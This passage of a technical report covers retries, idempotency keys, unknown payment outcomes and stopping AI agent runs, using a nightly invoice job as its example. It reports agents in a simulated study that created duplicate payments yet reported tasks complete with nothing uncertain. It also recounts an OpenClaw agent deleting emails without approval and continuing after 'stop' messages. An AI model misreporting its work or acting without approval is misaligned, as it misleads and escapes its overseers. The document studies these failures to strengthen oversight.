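The researchers then repeated the 11-agent scenario with parts of HiveMind switched off. The simulated API allowed 60 requests a minute and produced random errors at a combined rate of 13%.

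| Configuration | Agents that died, of 11 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full HiveMind | 0 | 0% |
| No limit on simultaneous requests | 0 | 0% |
| No tracking of rate limits | 0 | 0% |
| No slowing down after errors | 1 | 9.1% |
| No retries | 7 | 63.6% |
| Only the limit on simultaneous requests | 9 | 81.8% |

Agyemang and colleagues expected the limit on simultaneous requests to be enough, but concluded that retries matter most. The set-up made this result very likely, because limiting simultaneous requests can't prevent random errors. If 13% of calls fail at random and an agent stops at its first error, it has only an even chance of completing five calls.

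The samples are also small. With the full system, two of the 11 agents (18%) died in this same scenario in the main results, but none did in the table above. A difference of one or two agents between configurations therefore means little, although the difference between none and seven is harder to attribute to chance.

The researchers argue that a central program should handle retries, because agents that retry separately would all retry at once. They didn't test agents that retry separately with jitter, as AWS's client libraries do by default. The experiment is good evidence that retrying is better than failing at the first error, but it doesn't show whether agents need a central program to do it. In a further test with real models on local servers, which queue requests themselves, no agent failed with or without HiveMind.

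*ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) tested a proxy that moves conversations to a second model provider when the first one fails. In one test, 100 simultaneous conversations moved to a free tier of Google's Gemini that allowed 15 requests a minute. The provider rejected most of the requests, and each rejected client tried again exactly two seconds later, so the clients retried together. A hundred clients retrying every two seconds can send 3,000 requests a minute, or 200 times the limit. The proxy eventually ran out of network connections and crashed, and the share of conversations that continued with their history intact fell to zero.

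Pandey and Singh then switched to exponential backoff, with waits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, plus up to one second of random jitter each, and at most five attempts. They report 750 successful switches between providers without a dropped connection, and conclude that backoff with jitter is necessary and sufficient to prevent such a storm.

However, the successful runs also used Anthropic instead of Gemini as the second provider, so the new waits weren't the only change. With those waits, a client makes its five attempts within about 20 seconds, plus the time the provider takes to reply. At 15 requests a minute, Gemini would have needed about six minutes to serve all 100 conversations, so most would still have failed, though probably without crashing the proxy. Backoff and jitter spread requests out, but they can't make up for a provider's lack of capacity.

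*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes the storm again with different details. In this version, clients retried every second against a simulated provider, and 25% of requests failed permanently. Both accounts describe the same mechanism, but neither reliably estimates the damage. *Failure Atlas* also recommends a circuit breaker shared by all clients, which would at least make the excess requests fail quickly.

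A company with many agents on the same schedule can prevent much of this by spreading out their start times. It should also check that its backup provider's allowance covers all the jobs that might switch over at once.

### Whether a failed attempt spoils the next one

The retries discussed so far repeat a single request. An agent can also retry a whole failed task, and if it does so in the same session, the failed attempt stays in its history. Yang (2026) argues in *Why Retrying Fails* that this history makes further errors more likely, and models the effect mathematically.

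In the model, the first attempt succeeds with probability *p*₀ and every later attempt with a lower probability *p*₁. All *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁)ᴷ⁻¹. The probability of at least one success within *K* attempts is therefore

*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀)(1 − (1 − *p*₁)ᴷ⁻¹).

Yang estimates the two probabilities from results in Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*. Verdent's coding agent solved 76.1% of 500 software problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt had the same independent 76.1% chance, the agent would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang's formula gives the observed 81.2% if *p*₁ is 11.3%.

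This is weak evidence for the model. Yang reports an error below 0.001, but *p*₁ was free to vary and there was only one published figure to match, so a close fit was guaranteed. Verdent also doesn't say whether later attempts included the history of earlier ones. It describes "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" and compares them to developers who try something and then roll it back.

Differences in difficulty could produce the same figures even if no history carries over between attempts. Suppose the agent always solves 69.3% of the problems, solves another 13.6% half the time and never solves the remaining 17.1%. It would then solve 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, as Verdent reports. The success rate would drop after the first attempt because most of the problems left are ones the agent never solves.

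| Attempts allowed | Equal, independent attempts | Yang's model | Problems of mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.1% | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| 2 | 94.3% | 78.8% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 98.6% | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 83.3% | 82.1% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 91.9% | 82.9% |

Data in Yang's paper favour this second explanation. Two other coding agents in the paper, USEagent and OpenHands, started every attempt afresh. USEagent solved 33.2% of its problems on the first attempt and 49.5% within five. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, it would have solved 86.7% within five. OpenHands went from 26.8% to 44.1%, compared with a predicted 79.0%. Yang attributes these gaps to differences in difficulty and treats them as a separate issue. But fitting the formula to these agents gives a *p*₁ of about 7% for both, which would indicate a large "contamination" effect even though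 there was no earlier history to cause it.

Other figures from Verdent show that *p*₁ can't be assumed to hold for another agent. On a sample of 100 problems, Claude Code without its thinking mode solved 76% on the first attempt and 85% within three. The formula predicts about 81% within three attempts if *p*₁ is 11.3%, and *p*₁ would have to be about 21% to give 85%. The sample is small, so chance may explain some of the difference.

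The paper's proofs contain errors too. Two of them reverse inequalities, and one relies on *p*₁ being larger than *p*₀, which contradicts the model's main assumption. The success formula is correct, and so is the conclusion that clearing the history helps if the history is what lowers *p*₁. But Yang's formula for the best number of steps per attempt is wrong. A sign error makes it pick the number of steps at which the paper's own approximation of success is lowest.

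### Choosing a cap and clearing the history

A low cap on attempts makes sense under either explanation. In the table, a fourth attempt adds about two points in Yang's model and one point if the problems differ in difficulty. With Yang's *p*₁ of 11.3%, each additional success takes about nine retries. Two or three attempts at a whole task before a person takes over is therefore a reasonable starting point. The owner can adjust that number by checking the job's records to see how often second and third attempts succeed.

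Yang also recommends always clearing the history before a retry, but the direct evidence is mixed. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six very small models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Once the history contained a failed call, the probability that the models would choose that call again from a fixed set of options rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the increase came from the text of the call, which the models tended to copy whether or not it was marked as failed.

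This supports Yang's idea, at least for tiny models. But Woo and colleagues, summarizing the same study, report that models repeated the failed call most often when they retried from a clean history, probably because a model given the same prompt again tends to make the same choice. In Woo and colleagues' own experiments, removing the failed call made Meta's Llama models much worse at stopping when no retry could help. Keeping the call and adding a new message after it avoided that problem, but wasn't the best approach for every model.

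A short record of the failure may work better than the full history or none. Woo and colleagues report that a failure description written by the harness removed 76% of the effect that Gumaan measured. If the invoice run fails and starts again at 03:00, it could open a new session with a note such as "the lookup of order 441 failed because no such order exists". A fixed script should write the note from the error codes, so the failed run's mistaken reasoning doesn't carry over.

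The finance team can test this during the dry runs by having the harness choose at random, after each failed run, between continuing the old session and starting a new one with the note. Random choice would spread hard invoices across both groups, so a lasting difference in success would have to come from the old session's history.

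## When a failed action may already have taken effect

At 02:03, the harness sends the accounting system a request to pay invoice 4417 for $1,250. After a minute without a reply, the call times out. The payment now has an *unknown outcome*, meaning the harness can't determine whether it took effect. The usual retry rules don't help, because they are designed for failed calls that changed nothing.

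### What may have happened to the payment

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, distinguishes five hidden states of such a request. The table applies them to invoice 4417.

| What happened | What the agent receives | What the payment list shows just afterwards | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request got lost and never executed | Timeout | No payment | Send it again |
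| The request executed, but the reply got lost | Timeout | One payment | Nothing |
| The request is still in flight and will execute later | Timeout | No payment | Nothing |
| The request partly executed, so the payment exists but the invoice is still marked unpaid | Timeout | One payment | Mark the invoice as paid |
| The network delivered the request twice and both copies executed | Often an ordinary success message | Two payments | Recover one payment |

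When the call times out, the agent can't tell the first four cases apart. It can use the payment list to distinguish some of them, but the list is empty both when the request was lost and when it is still in flight. If new payments take a minute or two to appear, the list is also empty just after a payment has gone through.

At this point, resending the request may pay the supplier twice, and moving on may leave it unpaid. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, add a third risky option, canceling the payment by requesting a refund. If the original payment request was lost, the supplier may have to return $1,250 that it never received. A refund is safe only if the accounting system first checks that there was a payment to refund.

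When several databases share a transaction, a crash in one can leave the outcome uncertain, and the databases run a recovery protocol to settle it. An agent usually has no such protocol with an outside service, so the outcome of a failed request stays unknown until the service provides evidence of what happened or a safe way to retry.

### Why checking first isn't always enough

Checking the accounting system before resending a request works if the first request has already executed or never will. Li proves that this check can't always work when the first request may still be pending. The proof is short, and invoice 4417 can illustrate it.

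Suppose the harness follows some rule for when to check on a payment and when to resend it, and under that rule it always makes a lost payment within ten minutes of the timeout. We can then compare two nights under this rule.

- On Monday, the network loses the request. Only a second request can pay the supplier, so the harness resends at some point before 02:14.
- On Tuesday, the request sits in a queue inside the accounting system until 02:20. Up to that moment every check gives the same answer as on Monday, so the harness again resends before 02:14. At 02:20 the original request executes too, and the supplier has $2,500.

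Waiting longer before resending has the same flaw. If the harness waited an hour, a request delayed by two hours would still lead to a double payment. Never resending avoids the duplicate but leaves Monday's supplier unpaid.

The exception is a service with a known limit on the delay. Suppose the accounting system's documentation guarantees that a request executes within five minutes of being sent or not at all, and that new payments appear in the list within two minutes after that. The harness can then check at 02:10. If the list is still empty, the request will never execute, so resending is safe. Li notes that few APIs document such a limit.

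### How an idempotency key solves the problem

If the harness labels the payment request with an *idempotency key*, such as `pay-4417`, the service stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result and doesn't pay again. Google's *Request identification* describes the same mechanism for Google's APIs, where the caller can supply a "request ID".

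Li's second proof concerns a harness that resends with the same key until it gets an answer. All copies of the request carry one key, so at most one of them can pay. The harness keeps sending until the service confirms the result, so at least one does. For invoice 4417, this works out as follows:

- If the first request got lost, the second one pays.
- If the first request executed, the service returns its result.
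- If the first request is still in flight, whichever copy the service handles first pays, and the other does nothing.
- If the network delivers a copy twice, the service ignores the repeat.
- If the first request executed only partly, the service finishes the work. Li has to assume that the service can resume interrupted work under the same key.

The harness never needs to determine which of these happened. If a retry cap stops it before a response arrives, the supplier still can't receive two payments, but it remains unknown whether the payment went through.

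The key protects only requests that carry it, so the first attempt must include it. Every retry must use the same key, which is a reason for the harness to build it from the invoice number instead of letting the model write one. The service must also still have the key on record when a retry arrives. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the company may delete keys once they are 24 hours old, and it treats a later request with a deleted key as new. Lead Bank keeps keys for 48 hours.

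An idempotency key that lasts 24 hours may expire before a nightly job retries a payment. If the payment times out at 02:03 on Tuesday and Wednesday's run resends it at 02:05, the key may have expired and the supplier may be paid twice. With a 48-hour lifetime, Wednesday's attempt would be safe but Thursday's might not be. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises callers to retry with the same key and parameters for up to 24 hours, then stop and find out what happened. An accounting system that refuses any second payment for the same invoice gives longer protection because that rule doesn't expire.

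Stripe also returns an error if a repeated key arrives with different parameters. If the agent words the payment's description differently the second time, the request fails. This avoids paying twice but leaves it unclear whether the first payment went through. The harness should therefore save the first request and resend it unchanged. If somebody has to correct the amount, the corrected payment needs a new key, and the harness shouldn't send it until it has confirmed the outcome of the original.

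### How often agents create duplicates

Li built LIMBO to see how agents cope with unknown outcomes. It simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. One of its twelve kinds of task is similar to the invoice job: the agent charges two or three customers and then emails the finance team. Of the eleven kinds of write that create something new on every call, only two accept an idempotency key.

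LIMBO can break a chosen write in twelve ways. Eight are ambiguous or hidden, such as a timeout after the write has executed, a request that executes 90 seconds late, or a request that the network delivers twice. The other four produce a clear error, such as a rate limit. The agent can check the services, wait on a simulated clock, or ask a simulated operator who knows what really happened. At the end it files a report that can list actions it is unsure about. Li then compares the result with an effect ledger, the simulation's record of every write that took effect. A duplicate counts even if the agent later refunds it.

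The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models from five companies. Li ran the models in a minimal harness and in three production harnesses: GitHub's Copilot CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Nous Research's Hermes. The table shows how often the agents created a duplicate in the minimal harness. It leaves out GPT-4.1, which completed only part of the test.

| What happened to the request | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
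|---|---|---|
| Executed, but the reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Executed, but the service reported a server error | 8% | 47% |
| Executed 90 seconds late | 56% | About 70% |
| Delivered twice | 74% | 75% |

After a timeout, the frontier models nearly always check whether the action took effect before they retry it. This works if only the reply was lost. If the request is still in flight, the agent finds nothing and resends, and then both requests execute. In 123 runs the agent waited at least a minute before resending, and all 123 still produced a duplicate. Nearly all of these runs involved services whose lists update with a delay. The agents measured that delay from the error message, but it began when the request executed, which was later and at a time they couldn't know.

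The 74% mostly reflects how many of the simulated writes lacked protection. The rate was 74% or 75% for all eight models, because a request that the network delivers twice returns an ordinary success message, and the agent has no reason to do anything differently. The 56% combines rates that ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. In one published run, Astra asked the operator about a timed-out post instead of sending it again. When a request was late and the agent never resent it, 99% of runs avoided a duplicate.

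An unreliable check on whether a write took effect can be worse than no check. When agents had no way to look up a write's result, they asked the operator in 87% of cases and duplicated 13% of the writes. When they had a lookup, they trusted it and duplicated 28% of the writes if it was always current and 31% if it lagged.

Li then changed the services so that every write accepted a key, and left everything else as it was. Across four models, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached keys in 98% of the runs with a fault, without being told to. The rate fell from 61% to 9% for late requests and from 74% to 7% for requests delivered twice. Agents resent a late request with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates of late requests came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key or changed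 the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to it. A harness that fixes one key per payment would prevent both mistakes.

The choice of harness made little difference. With the original services, the minimal harness and the three production ones had duplicate rates between 26% and 30%. But when Li added a layer that silently resent failed requests, as many network clients do by default, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The layer turned every lost reply into a duplicate before any error reached the model.

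In 90% of the 1,279 runs with at least one duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. Many of these agents could not have known about the duplicate, because a request delivered twice looks like a success and a late one may execute after the agent has finished. But an agent that resent a payment after a timeout knew that the outcome of the first attempt was unclear and could have reported that. In the invoice job, the finance team would read "filed ten payments" in the email and have no reason to look for an eleventh.

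These rates apply only when a fault has occurred, so they don't show how often a real job pays twice. The rate for late requests also depends on the 90-second delay that Li chose. In one respect, the study probably understates how often agents duplicate actions, because every task ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. Without that sentence, duplicates rose from 58% to 71% for late requests and from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could settle. The second increase came mainly from the weaker models. Adding such a sentence to the invoice job's prompt is therefore worthwhile, though it can't replace a key.

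### Letting the harness do the checking

A harness can also check whether the action took effect before every retry, without relying on the model to do so. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested this with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model. After an ambiguous error, the paper's wrapper tests whether the intended result exists and resends the request only if it doesn't. The test must also check the result's contents. A row for invoice 4417 might be present but lack its amount, so the wrapper compares both the invoice number and the amount.

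The experiment consisted of 300 runs on two simulated tasks, activating a customer and recording an invoice. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 72% to 20% for customer activation and from 76% to 20% for invoice recording.

The comparison is biased in the wrapper's favour, because the prompt for the unprotected agent told it to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The frontier models Li tested already check without help. When Li added a similar wrapper to four models, the share of runs with no missing or duplicate action changed by one percentage point or less for three of them and rose from 59% to 62% for the weakest. The best change of prompt raised the weakest model's share to 67%.

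Five sentences of advice in the prompt therefore helped the weakest model, Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, more than the wrapper did. The advice included a reminder that a timed-out action may already have taken effect.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues also tested a version that checks but never resends. It produced duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with 28% for the full wrapper and 42% for the unprotected agent. Most of the benefit came from checking, and resending reintroduced some of the risk.

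Their recipe for keys combines the agent's name, the action, the contents of the request and a block of time. If the harness recomputes the key for a later attempt, a new time block or a reworded description gives a different key, and the service treats the attempt as a new payment. A key for invoice 4417 should contain nothing that can change between attempts.

If a harness checks before retrying, its designers should also be careful how they describe that check to the model. One of Li's wrappers added a note saying that the wrapper would verify before any identical retry. In runs with a late request, the note reduced how often GPT-6 Sol asked the operator from 12% to 3%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The model relied on a check that couldn't detect requests still in flight.

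### Whether a model reuses the right key

If the model chooses the key, small changes in wording can affect its choice. RetryBench, the test from Liu and colleagues, gives a model one decision to make after a timeout. The prompt contains the original key and an explanation that reusing it is safe. Some versions also contain a second key, which offers no protection.

The smallest of three GPT-5.6 models, Luna, reused the original key in all 40 decisions when the prompt contained no other. The results changed when Liu and colleagues added one line about the second key:

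| Description of the second key | Reused the original key | Used the second key | Left the task unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |

Results were similar with three more phrasings of each kind. The model decided correctly 113 of 120 times with neutral descriptions and 27 of 120 times with those containing "recovery key". The other two models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly all 40 times with each description in the first test.

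The effect is large, but it comes from one model, with its reasoning mode off, on four software tasks. RetryBench, LIMBO and the verify-before-retry experiment are all simulations, so they don't show how real services behave. A harness that attaches the key itself avoids the problem, because the model no longer chooses the key.

### When the service offers no key

Many tools may not give the agent a standard way to send a key. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to services. The protocol lets developers mark a tool as safe to repeat, but this mark is an unenforced yes-or-no hint and doesn't supply a key. A tool can still accept a key as an ordinary input, so their census doesn't show how many do.

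Before the job goes live, the finance team can ask the accounting system's vendor what a lookup proves. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an accurate answer from a final one. "No payment for invoice 4417" can be true at 02:05 while the payment request is still in a queue. The harness can safely resend the request only if the answer means the original has ended and can't execute later.

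If the vendor guarantees a maximum delay, the harness can wait that long before checking and resending the request. Li tested this on late requests, using a fixed wait.

| Method | Exactly once, 90-second delay | Exactly once, delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average simulated time with the variable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides alone | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
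| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write, attached by the harness | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Waiting worked even better than keys when the delay was short and the wait was longer than the delay. With the variable delay, even an hour was too short in 18% of cases. An hour also exceeds the invoice run's 30-minute limit, but a seven-minute wait would fit. The agent can handle the other invoices in the meantime, and the harness can check on invoice 4417 at the end.

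Without a key or a known maximum delay, the owner has to choose between risking a repeated action and risking a missed one. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* notes that it is relatively simple to perform an action at most once, by sending a single request, or at least once, by repeating the request until a confirmation arrives. The invoice job can use both methods. The harness can resend the summary email after a timeout because a second copy does no harm. It should send each payment request only once, because a supplier can usually wait until morning if the payment didn't go through.

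The harness should record payment 4417 as "unknown". If it recorded the payment as failed, the next run would treat the invoice as unpaid and pay it again. The record has to block every further payment for that invoice, including one with a different amount or description, until somebody has confirmed whether the original payment went through. The summary should list payment 4417 separately from payments that the accounting system has confirmed or refused.

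Fixed code can make most of these decisions. Zhu and colleagues gave two small open models a series of simulated failures, with a safety check that blocked dangerous actions. The models safely completed 9 of 58 cases when they had only the evidence, and 30 when a planning program also recommended the next step. On the 37 scenarios from which those cases came, a set of fixed rules with no language model completed 28, as many as the planner. Both the rules and the planner had a full list of what might have happened. Real services seldom provide such a list, but for one kind of payment the finance team can write most of it.

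The remaining cases go to a person. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the hand-off contain the original request, its known effects, the possibilities still open, the work left to do, the permitted next steps and the resources already used. For invoice 4417, the note could read: "The agent requested a payment of $1,250 at 02:03 and got no reply. No payment was visible at 02:10, but the request may still execute. Nine other payments are confirmed. Please check with the accounting system's vendor before paying again." A clerk who saw only "payment failed" would probably pay the invoice by hand at 09:00, and the supplier could still end up with two payments.

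## Stopping a run from outside

Sometimes a person has to stop a run before the agent finishes or reaches a hard limit. Suppose the bank flags one of the night's payments as suspicious at 02:04, and an automated call wakes the finance manager. She opens the scheduler on her phone and presses "Stop". That button could do any of four things, depending on the product.

| Act | What it ends | What can continue |
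|---|---|---|
| Pausing the schedule | Future starts | The run in progress |
| Cancelling the run | The agent loop | Tools that have already started, background processes, sub-agents |
| Killing the processes | The programs on that machine | Requests already sent, work on other machines |
| Revoking the credentials | New requests that use them | Requests the service has already accepted, and the agent itself, which still costs money |

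When an owner pauses a task in Solace, a run in progress continues until it finishes, but the scheduler skips a retry that is waiting to start. Restarting the scheduler's host process doesn't end the run either. Kubernetes' *CronJob* likewise says that in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs in containers, suspending or editing a scheduled job doesn't affect runs that have already started. If the manager added "make no more payments" to the prompt during a run, only the next night's run would receive it.

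A pause can also cause an unexpected start later. Kubernetes counts launches scheduled during a suspension as missed and starts missed jobs immediately when the suspension ends, unless the owner has set a starting deadline. If the manager suspended the invoice job on Tuesday night and lifted the suspension at 11:00 on Thursday, the agent could start paying invoices at 11:00. A deadline of one hour would prevent this.

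Cancelling a run may not stop every part of it. When somebody cancels a workflow on GitHub Actions, the server first checks the `if` condition on each running job, according to GitHub's *Workflow cancellation reference*. A job marked `if: always()` keeps running. If a job that sends payments has this condition, cancelling the workflow won't stop it.

The status on the screen is weak evidence that a run has stopped. In *CI or CD process does not receive SIGTERM on termination*, a GitLab user reports a job that the web page showed as cancelled while its process kept running. In Anthropic's cloud tasks, "Cancelled" means that somebody archived the session of a run that didn't fail, which includes runs that finished successfully.

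Revoking a credential can stop a run only if the run needs that credential. In Anthropic's system, a task's owner can delete the token that lets other programs start the task, and the deletion takes effect at once. But that token can only start runs, so deleting it doesn't affect a run already in progress.

### Typing "stop" to the agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved, but it started deleting emails without her approval. Willison (2026) reproduces her post and describes a screenshot of her messages to the agent. At 6:00 PM she asked what was going on, then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" at one-minute intervals. The agent continued, and she had to run to the computer it was working on. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's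 Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

Yue says her inbox was so large that the harness shortened the history and lost her original instruction. That explains why the deletions started, but not what happened to her later messages.

OpenClaw had a stop that the harness enforced. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that readers later told Yue a plain "stop" was hard-coded, and the code change in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* confirms this. Before that change, the harness recognised the command `/stop` and six single words, such as "stop" and "abort", but only when one of them was the whole message. None of Yue's messages matched, so the harness would have treated them as ordinary text for the model.

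An ordinary text message can reach the model late. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, a message sent during a run now reaches the model at the next "model boundary" by default, and other settings hold it until the run ends. One of the agent's commands in the screenshot carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". A message that waits for such a command to finish arrives too late to save the emails.

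The model can also misread a message that arrives in time. For example, "Do not do that" might refer to the whole clean-up or only to the last command. Researchers have begun to measure how agents respond to requests to stop. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown messages into recorded conversations, and *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) inserts halt notices into a tool's output.

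An enforced stop doesn't depend on how the model interprets a message, because the harness stops calling the model and running its tools. OpenClaw (2026) added more stop phrases in version 2026.2.24, including the three that Yue had typed. The match is still strict, so "please stop deleting my emails" goes to the model. Strict matching prevents a message such as "stop paying Smith until Monday" from ending a run, but a button or a fixed command is safer than relying on the user to remember the right phrase.

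The invoice job may have no chat window, so the manager needs a switch that she can reach from her phone and that the harness reads, such as a "stop requested" field in a database.

### The steps of an orderly stop

The harness should refuse new tool calls as soon as it receives the stop. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) compares checking for a stop once per step with checking before every tool call and every request to the model. Checking once per step adds little overhead, but a new tool call can still start after the stop arrives. Checking before every call and request prevents this. If the agent has requested all ten payments in one answer, a harness that checks only between answers would send every remaining payment before it detected the stop.

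Next, the harness lets the current call finish or cuts it off. Cutting it off is difficult. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, using tiny programs that ran without a model and logged when each action took effect. None guaranteed that a stopped run would have no further effects.

Cancelling a run may not stop a tool that the framework runs in a separate thread, a line of work within the same program. The framework stops waiting for the thread, but the thread carries on and can still send a payment. Khan calls this a *cancellation orphan*. A *timeout zombie* is an action that takes effect after the framework has reported a timeout. One framework avoids the problem by not applying its own timeout to a tool that it can't cancel.

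A pause for approval can also let other actions through. In all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, other actions requested in the same step went ahead during the pause. For example, an invoice agent that requested a large payment and the summary email together could send the email while the payment waited for the manager. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with real models, but on more natural customer-service tasks the models made their writes one at a time. The tests show that these gaps exist, and 13 public incidents support some of them, but this evidence doesn't show how often a nightly job would run into one.

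Khan's remedy is a small program outside the framework that has to approve each side effect before it can happen. After a stop, it approves nothing more. It blocked every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond per write. However, it can't stop an action that bypasses it or one it has already approved.

The harness then records what has finished, what is still in progress and why the run stopped. The reason has to be accurate. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, when a stop closes an open approval request, the model receives the message "denied, do not retry". An invoice agent that later read this message would treat the payment as rejected by the manager, when she had only stopped the run.

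The next things to stop are the processes and sub-agents that the run started. Products differ in how much one command stops. OpenClaw's `/stop` ends the current run, clears queued follow-up messages and stops the run's sub-agents. For background processes, though, OpenClaw's instructions are to ask the agent to kill them, which again relies on the model. Claude Code has one key combination for cancelling the model's current output and another for killing background sub-agents. A harness can end local processes together by putting them in one *process group*, a set that the operating system can signal as a unit. Sub-agents on other machines need separate stop requests.

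Withdrawing the credentials comes late in the sequence because the harness may need them to check on the last payment. Ideally, the harness loses permission to create payments at the start but keeps permission to read them. If the harness doesn't respond to the stop, the manager should revoke everything immediately. The job needs its own token because revoking a shared one would also stop other jobs.

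How quickly a revocation takes effect depends on how services check tokens. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) compares two methods. Services can check every token with a central server, which slows each request, or they can rely on tokens that expire after about five minutes. An invoice run normally takes six minutes, so five more minutes of access could be enough to finish most of it, which makes central checks worth the delay here.

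*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation largely unsolved where agents pass credentials on to other agents, and suggests limiting how many times a credential can be used. If the invoice token allowed ten payment requests and the agent had used six, at most four more could go through before a late revocation, worth up to $20,000 in total under the $5,000 cap.

The last step is to confirm that nothing left over from the run can still act. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give an example in which the service has acknowledged the cancellation, the token is revoked and the local process has exited, but a worker on another machine can still carry out the action because a queue there had already accepted a message from the run. In their small simulated tests, cancellation alone failed to stop an already scheduled action both times.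 Ending the run's authority centrally also failed to stop it in the one test of that method. Adding a barrier at the receiving service blocked it in both tests.

Zhu and Wang therefore allow three answers: the run has lost every way to act, it hasn't, or the evidence is insufficient. When the evidence is insufficient, a timeout never justifies concluding that the run has lost every way to act. For the invoice job, the best barrier would be a setting that makes the accounting system reject any payment from this run that it hasn't already accepted. Without such a setting, "we can't tell yet" may be the only accurate status for a while.

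### Grace periods

Most platforms stop a program in two stages. They signal it to exit, wait for a *grace period* and then kill it. The program can use the grace period to go through the steps above, but it can't respond to the final kill.

| | Kubernetes | GitHub's pipeline service |
|---|---|---|
| Request to exit | TERM signal to the first process in each container | Interrupt signal to the step's first process, then TERM after 7.5 seconds |
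| Forced kill | 30 seconds after the stop begins, by default | 2.5 seconds after TERM |
| Last resort | Deletion without waiting for confirmation, if somebody forces it | Forced termination by the server after 5 minutes |

The invoice job's calls can take up to 60 seconds, so either platform could kill the harness while it waits for the accounting system to respond. Owners can lengthen the grace period in Kubernetes, and 120 seconds would leave time to finish one call and write the record. On GitHub's service, the harness has only ten seconds. Because the harness can be killed at any moment, it should save a note such as "payment seven requested" before it sends the request.

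The request to exit may also not reach the harness. Both platforms send it to the first process, which is often a short shell script that started the harness. *github actions signal handling demo* notes that signals don't pass to child processes automatically, so a long task started from a script dies without a chance to clean up. The script can avoid this by using the shell's `exec` command to replace itself with the harness, which then receives the signal directly.

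*Terraform under AzureCLI@2 never sees your cancel* describes this failure in Azure DevOps, another build service with the same default waiting times as GitHub. Cancelling a pipeline killed Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud infrastructure, before it received any signal, so it left behind the lock that prevents two runs from changing the same infrastructure at the same time. A lock left by the invoice run could block the job every night until somebody removed it.

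According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, a forced deletion removes the system's record of a program without waiting for confirmation that the program has ended, and a replacement with the same name can then start. Two runs of an invoice agent, for example, could briefly be active together.

### The invoice job, stopped after payment six

Suppose the agent has requested all ten payments in one answer, and the harness is sending them one after another. The accounting system confirms the sixth at 02:04:00. The harness sends the seventh at 02:04:05, and the manager's stop arrives at 02:04:10.

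| | After an orderly stop | After an immediate kill |
|---|---|---|
| Payments one to six | Confirmed and recorded | Confirmed, but the job's record may be incomplete |
| Payment seven | Usually settled by a reply within 60 seconds, otherwise unknown | Unknown |
| Payments eight to ten | Never sent | Never sent |
| Summary email | Replaced by a notice from fixed code | Missing |

Killing the harness, the program that runs the agent, doesn't cancel a payment request it has already sent. Revoking the agent's access token may not help either. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that revocation after a timeout blocks a retry but doesn't establish whether the service completed the original request. If the payment went through, stopping the run doesn't reverse it, and someone has to ask the bank to recall it.

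An immediate stop limits further harm, and an orderly one avoids half-finished work. In the invoice job, an orderly stop gives the manager most of both benefits. Like an immediate stop, it makes the harness refuse payments eight to ten right away, so no new payment begins while it waits a minute for the seventh reply. Because of that wait, she probably has one less payment to investigate in the morning.

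Choosing between killing a run immediately and letting its current call finish is harder when that call is doing the damage. If a single command is deleting emails in a loop, waiting for it to finish could delete the rest of the inbox, so killing it is better. A command that is moving records between two databases might be better left to finish, because killing it halfway could leave some records in both or in neither.

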